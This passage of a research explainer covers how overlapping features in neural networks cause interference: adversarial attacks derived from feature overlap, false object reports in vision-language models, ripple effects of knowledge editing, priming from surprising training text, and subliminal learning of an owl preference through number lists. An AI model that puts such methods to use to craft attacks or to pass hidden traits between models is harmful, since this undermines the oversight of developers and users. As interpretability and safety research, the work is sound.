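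A bias of −0.618 would prevent this, but then the network would miss any lone feature weaker than 0.618. Training settles this trade-off according to how often each case occurs. Suppose every feature is present 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A single feature then appears alone in about one input in 21, while one of the five troublesome pairs appears alone in about one in 2,000. More generally, Elhage and colleagues split the loss by the number of features present and show that when features are rare, inputs with one feature or none dominate it. The filter therefore suits combinations that were common in training but can fail on rare ones.

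In larger layers, many weak overlaps can add up. With the typical cosine of 0.03 from Guo and colleagues' formula, 50 features present at strength 1 typically shift the reading of an absent feature by only about 0.2 in total, because some raise it and others lower it. If all 50 raised it, the total would be 1.5, more than the feature would produce by being present.

A network can also avoid false responses by arranging features so that the errors cancel. Prieto and colleagues show that the errors can cancel completely, even without a ReLU, if the features follow few enough patterns of co-occurrence. In their network, "December" boosts "Christmas", but the months' effects cancel out when all twelve are present. This makes sense because a passage that mentions every month probably isn't about Christmas. Real text follows such patterns only roughly, so the bias and the ReLU still have to remove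 the remaining errors.

### Connections left over from sharing space

The 0.309 between two neighbours in the pentagon is a virtual weight, the direct effect of one feature on another. Researchers calculate it by multiplying the connection strengths along the path between the two features. The pentagon has 25 virtual weights, counting each feature's effect on itself, but the network stores only ten numbers, two for each of its five arrows. It can't adjust one virtual weight without changing others, so some may be useless or harmful by-products. Researchers at Anthropic call such by-products interference weights.

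Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied interference weights in a toy network that compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions. They call the work very preliminary. They considered two definitions. The first compares each virtual weight with the ideal value it would have if the network did not need to compress anything. The second counts a weight as interference if setting it to zero doesn't raise the loss.

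A second network trained from a different random start had useful weights that resembled those of the first, but its interference weights were unrelated. The features in this experiment were independent, so nothing in the data favoured one set of neighbours over another.

Olah and colleagues also built a toy network with more complicated connections to learn, in which the useful and interfering weights overlapped in size. Researchers therefore can't always filter out interference by ignoring small weights.

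Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) identified interference weights in a network trained on real text in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. The network had one layer, 2.9 million adjustable numbers and a vocabulary of 4,096 words and word fragments. It had about 331 million virtual weights when they were written out in full.

One of their examples is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the name of a chemical that carries signals from nerves to muscles. After "IN", the model has to predict the final "E". But the largest virtual weight directly from "IN" to a next fragment is the one to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text.

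The model still predicts "E" because it adds up contributions from three routes. The direct route, which also uses the fragment's position, most strongly favours "Mrs". The route through attention, which brings in information from earlier text, favours "ely". The route through the layer's neurons favours "ATION". Only "E" gets fairly strong support from all three, so the other two routes outweigh each route's errors. This is the kind of correction that the third link of the chain concerns, but it works by competition between routes instead of by a threshold.

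Turner and colleagues measured virtual weights in two ways. Effectiveness is an estimate of how much removing a weight would change the model's output probabilities. For a weight w that leads directly to the fragment j, the formula is:

effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p_j (1 − p_j)

Here s is the strength of the feature the weight comes from, and p_j is the probability the model gives the fragment. A large weight has little effect if the other routes make its fragment very unlikely. For example, with s at 1, a weight of 4 towards a fragment with a probability of 0.00001 is over a thousand times less effective than a weight of 1 towards a fragment with a probability of 0.3. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN".

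A weight's helpfulness is how much the loss rises on average when researchers remove it. If the loss falls instead, the weight was harmful, as was the case for the weight from "IN" to "utions".

Removing the least effective 70 per cent of all virtual weights raised the loss by 0.0107, and removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.0702. The intact model had a loss of 3.38, and guessing evenly among all the fragments would give 8.32. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, nearly half were helpful on average, though most of those helped very little, so the small rise in loss doesn't mean that 85 per cent of the weights were interference. About 2.4 per cent of the weights provided 90 per cent of the help. The total help in the sample was about 13 times the total harm, and the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful.

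Training therefore left many stray connections in place but kept most of them from having much effect. But both measures are averages over text like the model's training data, so a weight that other routes outweigh there could have more influence on unusual text. The model was also tiny. Anthropic researchers had earlier found that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, connected features that were never active together in millions of words and word fragments. They suspected interference but had no evidence of its effect on performance.

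Turner and colleagues' evidence does not establish that the connection from "IN" to "utions" is a learned association, although it is lasting and unintended. They examined the model only after training and did not show that learning about one fragment had changed the response to the other. The training text also never gave the model a reason to connect the two.

Olah and colleagues think that work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, may be able to largely ignore interference weights, because these weights are essentially noise that doesn't reduce the loss and may increase it. They are not fully convinced, and say the idea "warrants serious scrutiny". It would be wrong in an important case if training one behaviour could affect another through accidental overlap. They also note that interference weights may help to cause adversarial examples, which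 matter for security.

### Inputs chosen to defeat the filter

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a network gets it wrong. A network with superposition seems vulnerable to this because an attacker can slightly raise many features that overlap with a chosen one, and their small effects on it add up. Ordinary inputs rarely contain such a combination, so training does little to teach the network to filter it out.

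In 2022, Elhage and colleagues measured how vulnerable their toy networks were to adversarial attacks of up to a tenth of the average input's size. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They were reluctant to draw conclusions about real networks because adversarial examples already had good explanations that did not involve superposition.

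In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) repeated the test with stronger attacks on 30 toy networks. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how rare the features were. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip when the features formed opposite pairs. They don't explain the dip, but one possible reason is that a feature in an opposite pair overlaps with only one other, so an attacker has few small effects to combine.

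Making features rarer also changes the inputs on which researchers test the network, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of overlap. Gorton and Lewis argue that this change should make networks look less vulnerable, which would hide the effect rather than create it.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Each input contained evidence for several classes, and the network had to compress the input into a narrow layer, then pick the class with the most evidence. The researchers could recalculate the correct answer after an attack altered the input, so they could tell whether the attack had caused a mistake or changed the correct class.

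When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions attacks succeeded, and the researchers could predict what they would look like. To make the network choose class k instead of class j, the best attack changes each input number in proportion to

v · (w_k − w_j)

where v is the direction that represents the input number in the narrow layer, and w_k and w_j are the directions the network uses to detect the two classes.

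Suppose five classes form a pentagon and an attacker wants the network to choose class 3 instead of class 1. The formula predicts an attack that raises the evidence for class 3 and lowers it for class 1. The attack also raises the evidence for class 4, which is beside class 3, and lowers it for class 5, which is beside class 1. These extra changes are 62 per cent as large as the main ones, although the attacker has no interest in class 4 or class 5. A standard attack program, which searches by trial and improvement without using the formula, found attacks whose cosine similarity with the predicted ones was between 0.92 and 0.97.

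The researchers also forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change the evidence for that class. This is the kind of intervention the fourth link requires, because the researchers altered the overlap and the effect changed as a result. But the experiment tested only how a trained network responds to an input, not what the network would learn from one.

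Attacks designed for one network worked on another only to the extent that the two networks gave each class similar neighbours. When the inputs were independent, networks with different random starts arranged the classes differently, and only 5 per cent of attacks carried over. When neighbouring classes in a fixed circular order tended to appear together, the networks learned almost the same arrangement, and 98 per cent of attacks carried over.

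The evidence from image classifiers is less clear. Stevinson and colleagues trained classifiers to sort small pictures into ten classes, with a narrow layer just before the output. When this layer had only two dimensions, the overlaps between classes predicted well how an attack would affect the eight classes it did not involve, with a correlation of 0.89. For example, an attack that made the network mistake a truck for a car also lowered the signal for a horse and raised that for a ship. But two dimensions is a severe restriction, and these networks classified only 59 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89 per cent and the correlation fell to 0.16. Some attacks still succeeded, so overlap in this layer is evidently not the only weakness.

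Much of the overlap in the image classifiers was not accidental either. Networks with different random starts learned similar neighbours, and classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, tended to be close together. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that networks can be vulnerable without it.

### Fewer features, fewer false responses

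Developers can make a network more resistant to adversarial examples by including them in its training. Gorton and Lewis found that this also reduces superposition. In the toy networks they compared, features overlapped about twice as much on average after ordinary training as after training that included adversarial examples.

Gorton and Lewis could not measure superposition directly in ResNet18, a widely used image classifier, so they relied on sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders reconstructed the internal states of more attack-resistant versions of the network more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. Strong attacks also activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder features in the network's last stage as ordinary pictures did. Both results fit an explanation based on overlap, but they are indirect. Any attack that pushes a network into an unusual state might activate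 extra features. Gorton and Lewis also could not change the superposition in ResNet18 to see whether its resistance changed.

Training could reduce overlap by separating the same features better or by representing fewer features. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) found that toy networks represented fewer. He created 30 features with large values and 70 with values only a thirtieth as large. He treated the weak ones as "non-robust", meaning that they are useful on ordinary inputs but easy for an attacker to disturb. Training with attacks made the network drop exactly those 70 at all four levels of sparsity he tested, while ordinary training dropped none at the two highest levels.

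The result is neat partly because of the experiment's design. The attacks were a tenth of the typical input's size, which the strong features largely determined, so an attack could be several times as large as a weak feature's maximum value. Dropping a weak feature also adds very little to the loss, because the loss depends on squared errors. In real networks, features that are easy to disturb may also be valuable, which would make it harder to choose whether to drop them. Elimadi also chose the range of sparsity in which the effect appeared consistently. His explanation is plausible, but so far he has tested it only in toy networks.

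If this result holds more widely, a network made resistant to these false responses gives fewer of them partly because it has stopped representing some real features.

### A purple heart that isn't there

False responses can also occur without an attacker. Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, sometimes report objects that aren't there. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (Savietto, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether overlap could explain such mistakes in three open models.

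The researchers first estimated a direction for each of 36 combinations of colour and shape, such as a purple heart. They averaged a model's internal states over pictures of that object alone and subtracted the average over all the objects. Altering the models' internal states along such directions changed which objects the models reported, which shows that the models use them. The researchers then showed the models pictures with 2 to 40 coloured shapes and asked whether a particular object was there. For each picture, they calculated the largest cosine between the direction of the object asked about and the direction of any other object in the picture.

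As this cosine increased, all three models more often reported seeing the object when it was absent and more often missed it when it was present. The correlation between cosine and accuracy ranged across the models from −0.69 to −0.88 when the object was absent and from −0.90 to −0.97 when it was present.

The researchers grouped pictures with similar cosines before calculating the correlations, which probably made them higher than they would be for individual pictures. Crowding could also explain part of the relation, because a picture with more shapes is more likely to contain one that closely resembles the object in question and may be harder anyway.

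Another of their tests separates overlap from physical similarity a little better. The models had to choose which of several coloured squares was most like a given colour. Their confidence correlated more strongly with similarity between their internal directions (about 0.8) than with distance on a standard colour wheel (0.6 to 0.7). But similarity between directions was not clearly better at predicting which square they chose. The way a model represents colours seems to affect at least its certainty in ways that the colours themselves don't fully explain.

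The overlap reflects what the objects have in common. Two objects had similar directions if they shared a colour or a shape, and much less similar ones if they shared neither. A picture of a purple star and a blue heart contains something purple and something heart-shaped, and the model wrongly combines the two into a purple heart. This is different from confusing two things only because a network ran out of space and stored them close together.

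Overlap also explains the false reports better than the missed objects. A purple star and a blue heart could both raise the signal for a purple heart, as features 1 and 3 raise the signal for feature 2 in the pentagon. But if a purple heart is also present, they should strengthen its signal rather than hide it. Savietto and colleagues attribute both kinds of mistake to overlap, but to explain the missed objects they would need a further step, such as competition between similar objects.

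None of these tests updated the models' weights, so the false reports are spurious co-activation rather than unintended associations. A model that reports a purple heart because the picture contains a purple star and a blue heart has not learned to associate stars with hearts, and it may answer the same question correctly about a picture of a green square.

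## How can training on one thing change the response to another?

Training changes a network's weights, which are the strengths of its connections. The same weights affect its responses to many inputs, so an adjustment that improves one response can change others.

### A single step of training

The simplest case is one output that takes a weighted sum of a layer's numbers:

y = w · h

Here h is the layer's state and w is a list of weights, one for each number in the layer. Suppose that feature A by itself puts the layer in state h_A, that the output is then y_A, and that the right answer is t. A common measure of the error is ½(t − y_A)². Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest, which here means adding a multiple of h_A:

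change in w = η(t − y_A) h_A

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Taking the dot product of this change with h_B, the state for feature B, gives the effect on B:

change in y_B = η(t − y_A)(h_A · h_B)

Training on A changes the response to B by an amount that depends on the learning rate, how wrong the response to A was, and how much the two states overlap, but not on the right answer for B.

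The two overlapping arrows from the graph-paper example have a dot product of 0.8. If η is 0.1 and the response to A is 0 when it should be 1, one step raises the response to A by 0.1 and the response to B by 0.08. The steps shrink as the error on A shrinks. If both responses start at 0, training ends with a response of 1 to A and 0.8 to B.

Real networks have many layers, and training usually changes all of them. The same reasoning works if the gradient takes the place of h. The gradient of a response lists, for every weight in the network, how fast the response would change if that weight rose slightly. With g_A and g_B for the two gradients, a small step gives:

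change in y_B ≈ η(t − y_A)(g_A · g_B)

For the single output, the gradient is just h. If training also changes the layer before it, so that h = Wx for an input x, the dot product has two parts:

g_A · g_B = h_A · h_B + (w · w)(x_A · x_B)

Two features can affect each other through an overlap in any layer that training changes, including one that nobody has examined. But overlapping states have no effect through weights that only one of the responses uses. If A and B have separate output weights, training A's doesn't change B's, however similar h_A and h_B are. Similarly, fear memories of two tones stayed distinct in the same cells of a mouse's brain because each tone had its own synapses.

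The formula applies to any behaviour that researchers can express as a number, so it is also relevant to hidden preferences that pass between models through numbers and to broad misbehaviour after narrow training.

### Help or harm

Whether a change in B is welcome depends on B's right answer, t_B. For a small step on A, the error on B changes by about:

−η(t − y_A)(t_B − y_B)(g_A · g_B)

If the responses to A and B are both too low and their gradients have a positive dot product, training on A also reduces the error on B, which researchers call transfer. If the response to B is already too high, the same step increases the error on B, and many researchers use "interference" only for this harmful case. For example, a network that represents cats and dogs similarly will correctly predict that dogs have fur when it learns that cats do, but it will also wrongly predict that dogs purr when it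 learns that cats purr.

### Three ways to train the pentagon

The five features of the pentagon are labelled A to E in order around it, and one output learns to respond to A. The weights start at zero, and there is no bias or ReLU. The table gives the responses once training has reduced the error as far as it can.

| Training examples | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
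| A = 1, B = 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.618 | 0.618 |
| A = 1, all others = 0 | 0.4 | 0.124 | −0.324 | −0.324 | 0.124 |

When A is the only training example, every step adds a multiple of h_A to w, and w ends up equal to h_A. The responses to B and E rise to 0.309, although neither B nor E was in the training data.

Adding B as a training example with a target of 0 removes the spread to B completely, because two weights can meet two requirements exactly. But to meet them, w has to turn away from B and towards E. The unwanted response to E, which has no corrective example of its own, doubles to 0.618.

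With all five features in the training data, the two weights cannot meet all five requirements. The weights with the smallest total squared error are 0.4 times h_A. The output then responds to A at only 0.4, which is also each feature's capacity in the pentagon, and still responds to A's neighbours at 0.124. More training on the same data would not reduce the error further.

Adding a bias and a ReLU would filter out the interference. With w equal to 1.447 times h_A and a bias of −0.447, the output is exactly 1 for A and 0 for each of the others, as long as the features appear one at a time. Whether a network has enough capacity therefore depends on both the number of dimensions and what its later stages can filter out.

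The spread therefore lasts only if corrective data is missing or the model has too little capacity to use it. Overlap alone isn't enough, since even the two arrows with a dot product of 0.8 can get separate responses. The weights (1, −1.33) give 1 for A and 0 for B. Learning these responses takes time, though. When training uses both examples equally in small steps, it moves the two responses together nine times as fast as it moves them apart. The response to B rises to about 0.34 before it falls back to zero, so stopping early leaves some of the spread in place.

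A language model's original training text is vast and corrects many such errors. But someone who later trains the model on a narrow set of examples, or changes a single fact, often supplies little data about what should stay the same.

### Two tasks in a row

Learners also stop getting corrective data for a task when they stop practising it and move to another. In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) compared about 300 people with small artificial networks in this situation. In task A, learners placed each of six plants on a ring, first at its summer location and then at its winter one. The winter location was always a fixed rotation from the summer one, such as 120 degrees clockwise. Task B used six new plants. The rotation stayed the same for some learners, changed by 30 degrees for others, and changed by 180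 degrees for the rest. All of them then went back to task A but got feedback only on the summer locations, so nothing corrected a wrong winter rule.

When task B's rotation differed from task A's by 30 degrees, the networks did fairly well at task B from the start, but when they returned to task A, they applied B's rotation to A's plants. When the rotations differed by 180 degrees, the networks learned task B more slowly but used the right rotation when they returned to task A.

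Each plant had its own input unit, so the inputs did not overlap. The overlap developed in the layer between input and output. When the two tasks used the same or similar rotations, networks represented both sets of plants in the same two dimensions, and training on task B overwrote what those dimensions had been used for. When the rotations were opposite, networks represented the new plants in two more dimensions at right angles to the first two.

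People behaved similarly, though less uniformly. Those whose rotation had changed by 30 degrees did better at the start of task B than those whose rotation had changed by 180 degrees, and were more likely to use B's rotation when they returned to task A. Of the 80 people who had learned task B, 38 mostly used B's rotation on their return and 42 mostly used A's. Holton and colleagues call these groups lumpers and splitters, respectively.

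Because the groups were defined by interference, the informative differences between them are in the other measures. Lumpers' accuracy fell by 0.06 at the switch to task B, and splitters' fell by 0.21. Lumpers also scored higher on a plant whose winter location they had never been shown (0.81 against 0.69). But they remembered individual plants less well. They scored 0.60 against 0.67 on the summer locations, which could not be worked out from a rule, and they recalled which half of the experiment a plant came from 76 per cent of the time, against 90 per cent for splitters.

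The researchers could produce either kind of network by changing the size of its starting weights. With small starting weights, the dimensions used for the two tasks ended up almost identical, and the networks always used B's rotation on their return. With large starting weights, the dimensions were about 75 degrees apart, and the networks used B's rotation with a probability of 0.20. This supports overlap as the cause in networks, although the starting weights also affect other aspects of learning. Holton and colleagues measured people's behaviour but not their brain activity, so the role of overlap in people is inferred. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning*, which compares a network with the human brain, also reports interference between tasks that were similar but not identical.

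The tasks shared dimensions because they were similar, and the least similar tasks interfered least. Accidental overlap would not produce this pattern. But these networks had spare dimensions. A network without them might have to represent even very different tasks in the same dimensions.

### Changing one fact

Facts in language models offer a more direct test, because researchers can change one and check thousands of others. Knowledge editing means altering a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a particular question, without retraining it on everything else. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) gives the example of making a model answer that Apple, instead of Google, developed the browser Chrome. The resulting changes in the model's answers about other facts are called ripple effects. Some are damage, but others are desirable, since a model that has learned that a person is Syrian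 should probably also revise its answer about that person's language.

Many editing methods treat one layer of the model as a memory that turns keys into values. The key k is the pattern of activity for the subject, such as Chrome, and the value v is a pattern that leads to the answer. The layer's weight matrix W maps k to v, so Wk = v. To edit a fact, the method calculates a change to W that makes the same key produce a new value.

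In 2024, Hu, Cao and colleagues, in *Knowledge in Superposition*, worked out what such an edit does to another fact with key k_j. If the edited fact has key k_e, the other fact's value changes by

p × (new value − old value), where p = (k_eᵀ C⁻¹ k_j) / (k_eᵀ C⁻¹ k_e)

This is the earlier update rule applied to a whole table of weights. The table C records which directions the stored keys use most, and its inverse gives less weight to overlap along those directions. Without C, p would be the dot product of the two keys divided by the squared length of the edited key, or 0.8 for the arrows on graph paper. The other fact's value doesn't change when p is 0, and it shifts by the full amount of the edit when p is 1. The effects of successive edits add up, and the earliest edits are followed by the most edits that could shift them.

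Hu and colleagues calculated p for pairs among 128 facts in eleven models. Most values were close to zero, but every layer of every model had some that were not. Larger models had less overlap. The researchers conclude that superposition is the fundamental reason models break down after dozens or hundreds of edits. Their derivation is good evidence that overlap is enough to cause interference within an edited layer. But it covers only one layer, and they measured the overlaps in unedited models, so how much of the breakdown comes from overlap is still unclear.

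Some of the strongest overlaps appeared in several models, so they are probably not random accidents of storage. In the first layer, p was above 0.95 for Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky. Editing a model to give Mayakovsky's native language as French also changed its answer for Bukovsky. Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1 also overlapped strongly. Hu and colleagues attribute these overlaps to the close relationship between the subjects, but the names in each pair also end in the same characters. Editing methods usually take the key from the last fragment of the name, and in the first layer the earlier words have had little chance to influence that key. The overlap may therefore come mainly from spelling, as with the neurons that respond to both meanings of "bank".

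Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, compared gradients instead of keys. For each pair of facts, they calculated the cosine between the gradients of the two answers' probabilities, which is the dot product from the general formula divided by the gradients' lengths. They then edited one fact in GPT-2 XL or LLaMA 2 and measured how well the model updated the other to match. The correlation between the cosine and the success of this ripple effect reached 0.85. However, the results fell into two clusters, probably successful and unsuccessful edits, and a gap between clusters can raise the overall correlation even if the cosine is a weaker predictor within each cluster.

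Overlap also helps explain some strange mistakes. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The statement and its negation had very similar gradients, so training that made one more likely also made the other more likely. When asked which language he speaks, the models tended to answer "Syria" instead of "Arabic". The gradient for the edited fact was closer to the gradient for "Syria" than to the gradient for "Arabic".

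Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between the cosine and the change in the answer's probability for facts that were logically independent of the edit and should have stayed the same. The cosine therefore predicted the desirable spread of an edit much better than its accidental damage. Qin and colleagues also stress that their results are correlational.

### A colour that turns up elsewhere

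New facts can also spread into a model's other answers during ordinary training. Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, trained a model on made-up facts that contradicted common knowledge. One was that mammals came to Earth 79 million years ago. The model then also used 79 for how fast mammals run and how far they travel. Mundane facts and randomly jumbled ones had this effect much more weakly.

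The false facts lasted for more than 10,000 further training steps on ordinary instructions, probably because this training changed the weights in a direction nearly perpendicular to the changes from learning a false fact. The cosine similarity between the two sets of changes was only 0.003, compared with 0.88 for two rounds of training on the same false fact. A perpendicular change does little to reverse an earlier one, so an unwanted association can survive a lot of further training if none of the examples correct it.

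In 2025, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues reported a much larger experiment in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. They used Gemini, Google's language model, to write 1,320 short texts that ranged from plain facts to scrambled words. Each contained one of 12 keywords (three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods). For each text, the researchers trained a fresh copy of a model, adding the text to 20 to 40 successive batches of other training data. They then tested how likely the model was to use the keyword in unrelated sentences on the same theme.

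After training on a text that claimed people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion, the model began to describe sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion. Sun and colleagues call this priming, the psychological term for one event influencing the response to a later one. Their priming score is the probability of the keyword, here "vermilion", after training divided by its probability before, averaged over the test sentences.

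This spread reached logically unrelated facts, since a claim about joy implies nothing about sand. But these test sentences all called for a colour, and priming was much weaker, though still present, in sentences that called for a country or a job. Training raised the score for "vermilion" in one context, and other contexts that call for a colour probably have overlapping representations. If so, the spread came from a real similarity between the sentences, not from an accident of how the model stores them.

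The best predictor of priming was how improbable the keyword was before training. Priming usually followed if the model had given the keyword a probability below about one in 1,000 in the new text, and there was very little priming above that threshold. The pattern held in three model families, PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama. It appeared after only three presentations of a text, even with 20 batches between them. It was much weaker when the text was only in the model's prompt and the weights did not change.

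The size of the error doesn't fully explain the threshold, although a larger error does produce a larger step in the update rule. With the usual loss for language models, the error for a word is 1 minus its probability, so it is 0.9 for a probability of 0.1 and 0.9999 for one of 0.0001, and a single step would hardly differ. But learning the surprising word takes a much larger total change, so more of that change could spread to other responses. Sun and colleagues tested this by checking whether priming grew along with memorisation during the first five steps. It did in PaLM 2, but not in Llama or Gemma. The researchers say the mechanism is still unknown.

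They found two ways to reduce priming. One was to rewrite a text so that it led up to the surprising word. For the claim that ripe bananas are vermilion, the new version first described them as "a bright red-orange color". Such rewriting made the keyword less surprising and reduced priming by a median of 75 per cent in PaLM 2 and about 50 per cent in Gemma and Llama, while the models still learned the original text. Rewriting changes more than the keyword's probability, but two other kinds of rewriting reduced priming less, which supports the idea that surprise helps cause priming.

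The other method was to undo the largest 8 per cent of the weight changes after training. In PaLM 2, this reduced priming by a median of 96 per cent and left memory of the text largely intact. Nobody knows why this works. In the 2024 study, undoing the largest 20 per cent of the changes erased the false fact itself.

### Which other facts change

In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) tested a simple way to predict which other facts might change when one fact in a model is edited. For a collection of 11,427 facts, they recorded the model's internal state as it read the last token of each subject's name, in a layer that helps it recall facts, and calculated the cosine between the states for different facts. They then tested five editing methods on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3, using 1,000 pairs of facts for each model. In each pair, they edited one fact and measured how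 much the model's output for the other changed.

The rank correlation between the cosine and the change was between 0.70 and 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for the gradient cosine of Qin and colleagues. Changes were generally small for pairs with a cosine below 0.7 and rose steeply above that.

Editing methods calculate their changes from the keys in the layers they edit, rather than taking small steps along the gradient, so the overlap of states in those layers affects other facts almost by design. This would explain why gradients did worse, even though the general formula is based on them. It also means the high correlations may not carry over to ordinary training.

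The researchers also chose pairs that covered a wide range of changes. This can raise a correlation, as Flor's choice of amputees may have done. When they repeated the comparison for every layer, the correlations for Llama 3 were only 0.62 to 0.71, even in the layer used for the main result.

A high cosine did not guarantee a change. In GPT-2 XL, the facts about the capitals of Denmark and Sweden had a cosine of 0.88, but editing Denmark's capital to London changed the probability of "Stockholm" for Sweden by only about 7 per cent. Baser and colleagues describe the cosine as a measure of risk and say they have shown correlation, not causation.

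The researchers are especially interested in effects on unrelated facts, such as a political edit that changes an answer about music. Many of the overlaps they found were between facts about different subjects, including 88 per cent of the links in one cluster of 1,149 facts in GPT-J. But different subjects can still be related, as Denmark and Sweden are. The correlations also pool all kinds of pairs, so they can't show how much of the damage reached facts unrelated to the edit.

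In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured wanted and unwanted spread separately. With five editing methods on GPT-J, on average 62.5 per cent of the related facts that should have changed did so, but 64.7 per cent of the nearby facts that should have stayed the same were lost. The second figure does not measure damage across all the model's knowledge, because these facts were close to the edited one but logically independent of it, such as the nationality of an athlete whose team had changed.

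Damage was more common when the keys of the facts to be preserved were close to the edited fact's key, and especially when they were close to one another. Intended changes spread best to related facts when the keys were moderately close. When the keys were very close, related facts that needed different new answers interfered with each other. Huang and colleagues did not vary closeness experimentally, so these results are also correlational.

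### Keeping an edit to unused directions

If interference comes from overlap, an edit should leave other facts intact if it changes the weights only in directions those facts don't use. AlphaEdit, an editing method from 2025, is based on this idea. It starts with a set of keys to preserve and allows only changes to the weight matrix W that map each key to zero. Those keys then produce the same values as before.

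In the example of arrows on graph paper, we can change the response to A without affecting B by starting with h_A, which is (1, 0), and removing the part that lies along h_B, which is (0.8, 0.6). This leaves (0.36, −0.48). Scaling it up until the response to A changes by 1 gives (1, −1.33), the same weights that training on both examples would produce. The response to B stays the same, but the change has a length of 1.67 instead of 1, so it could have a larger effect on a third, unprotected feature. In the pentagon, protecting any two features would leave no direction free for the edit.

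Park and colleagues also point out that AlphaEdit limits the change to the weights but not how the key and the new value are calculated, so both can contain much that is unrelated to the edit. For instance, the key for "Chrome" partly reflects that the word is a proper noun, so a change tied to that part could affect many other names. Their method, SUIT, calculates keys for 10,000 subjects, finds the directions that are active for nearly all of them, and removes those directions from the key. It also restricts the change in the value to two directions, one that promotes the new answer and one that supports the old.

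Huang and colleagues compared these methods with MEMIT, an earlier method without such limits, and with their own method, JNO. JNO plans the changes to related facts together, and makes smaller changes where a key overlaps with one that should be preserved. Each method made 2,000 edits in sequence to Llama 3. The table gives the percentage of edits that succeeded and a score out of 100 for leaving neighbouring facts unchanged.

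| Method | Edits that succeeded | Neighbouring facts unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 62.6 | 47.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 97.8 | 65.6 |
| SUIT | 98.8 | 73.9 |
| JNO | 97.9 | 76.6 |

Limiting the edits to less widely used directions improved both scores. MEMIT's low success rate also fits the derivation by Hu and colleagues, under which later edits should disturb earlier ones. Even the best methods changed many neighbouring facts, which isn't surprising, since nobody can list every fact an edit should preserve.

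These comparisons come closer to a causal test than the correlations do, because the researchers changed how far each edit could reach into shared directions and the damage fell. But the methods also differ in other ways. Removing JNO's penalty on changes that could affect preserved facts gives a more controlled comparison. Without it, two preservation scores on another set of edits fell by 16 and 19 points, while the success rate fell by only 1.4. But the penalty discourages large changes in general, as well as changes along overlapping keys. To separate these two effects, researchers would have to keep the edits the same size and vary only their overlap with other facts.

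## Does subliminal learning run through overlapping features?

Editing a fact in a language model mostly disturbs its answers about similar subjects. In subliminal learning, by contrast, a model picks up a trait from training data that seem unrelated to it. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model trained on lists of numbers generated by an owl-loving model came to prefer owls too. Because owls and numbers are unrelated, accidental overlap between their features is an obvious possible explanation.

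### Owls from number lists

Cloud and colleagues used two copies of the same model. They told one copy, the teacher, that it loved owls, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They kept only the answers that contained nothing but numbers, trained the other copy, the student, on them, and then asked the student about its favourite animal. In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025) give the size of the training set as about 30,000 examples and the success rate for owls in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano as 60 per cent.

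Training on numbers does not by itself make a model favour an animal. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested this with cats in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, using Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. The original model named cats in 3.1 per cent of 2,000 answers. A student trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite animal did so in 2.9 per cent, and a student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured cats did so in 91.1 per cent.

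The teacher and student usually have to start from the same model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the original experiments, the love of owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. However, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports weak transfer between different models.

### What the shared start does

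Cloud and colleagues proved that if the teacher and student start from the same weights, a small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher or at right angles to that direction, but never away (summarised in Madl, 2026, *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*).

The update rule for a single training step shows why. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared start by Δ, and g is the gradient of some output, such as the score for a particular number. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about g · Δ, so imitating it moves the student's weights by η(g · Δ)g. The dot product of this step with Δ is

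η(g · Δ)²

which can't be negative. The theorem applies to any output, including one that has nothing to do with owls. But it doesn't say how far the student moves, or whether it moves far enough to change its favourite animal.

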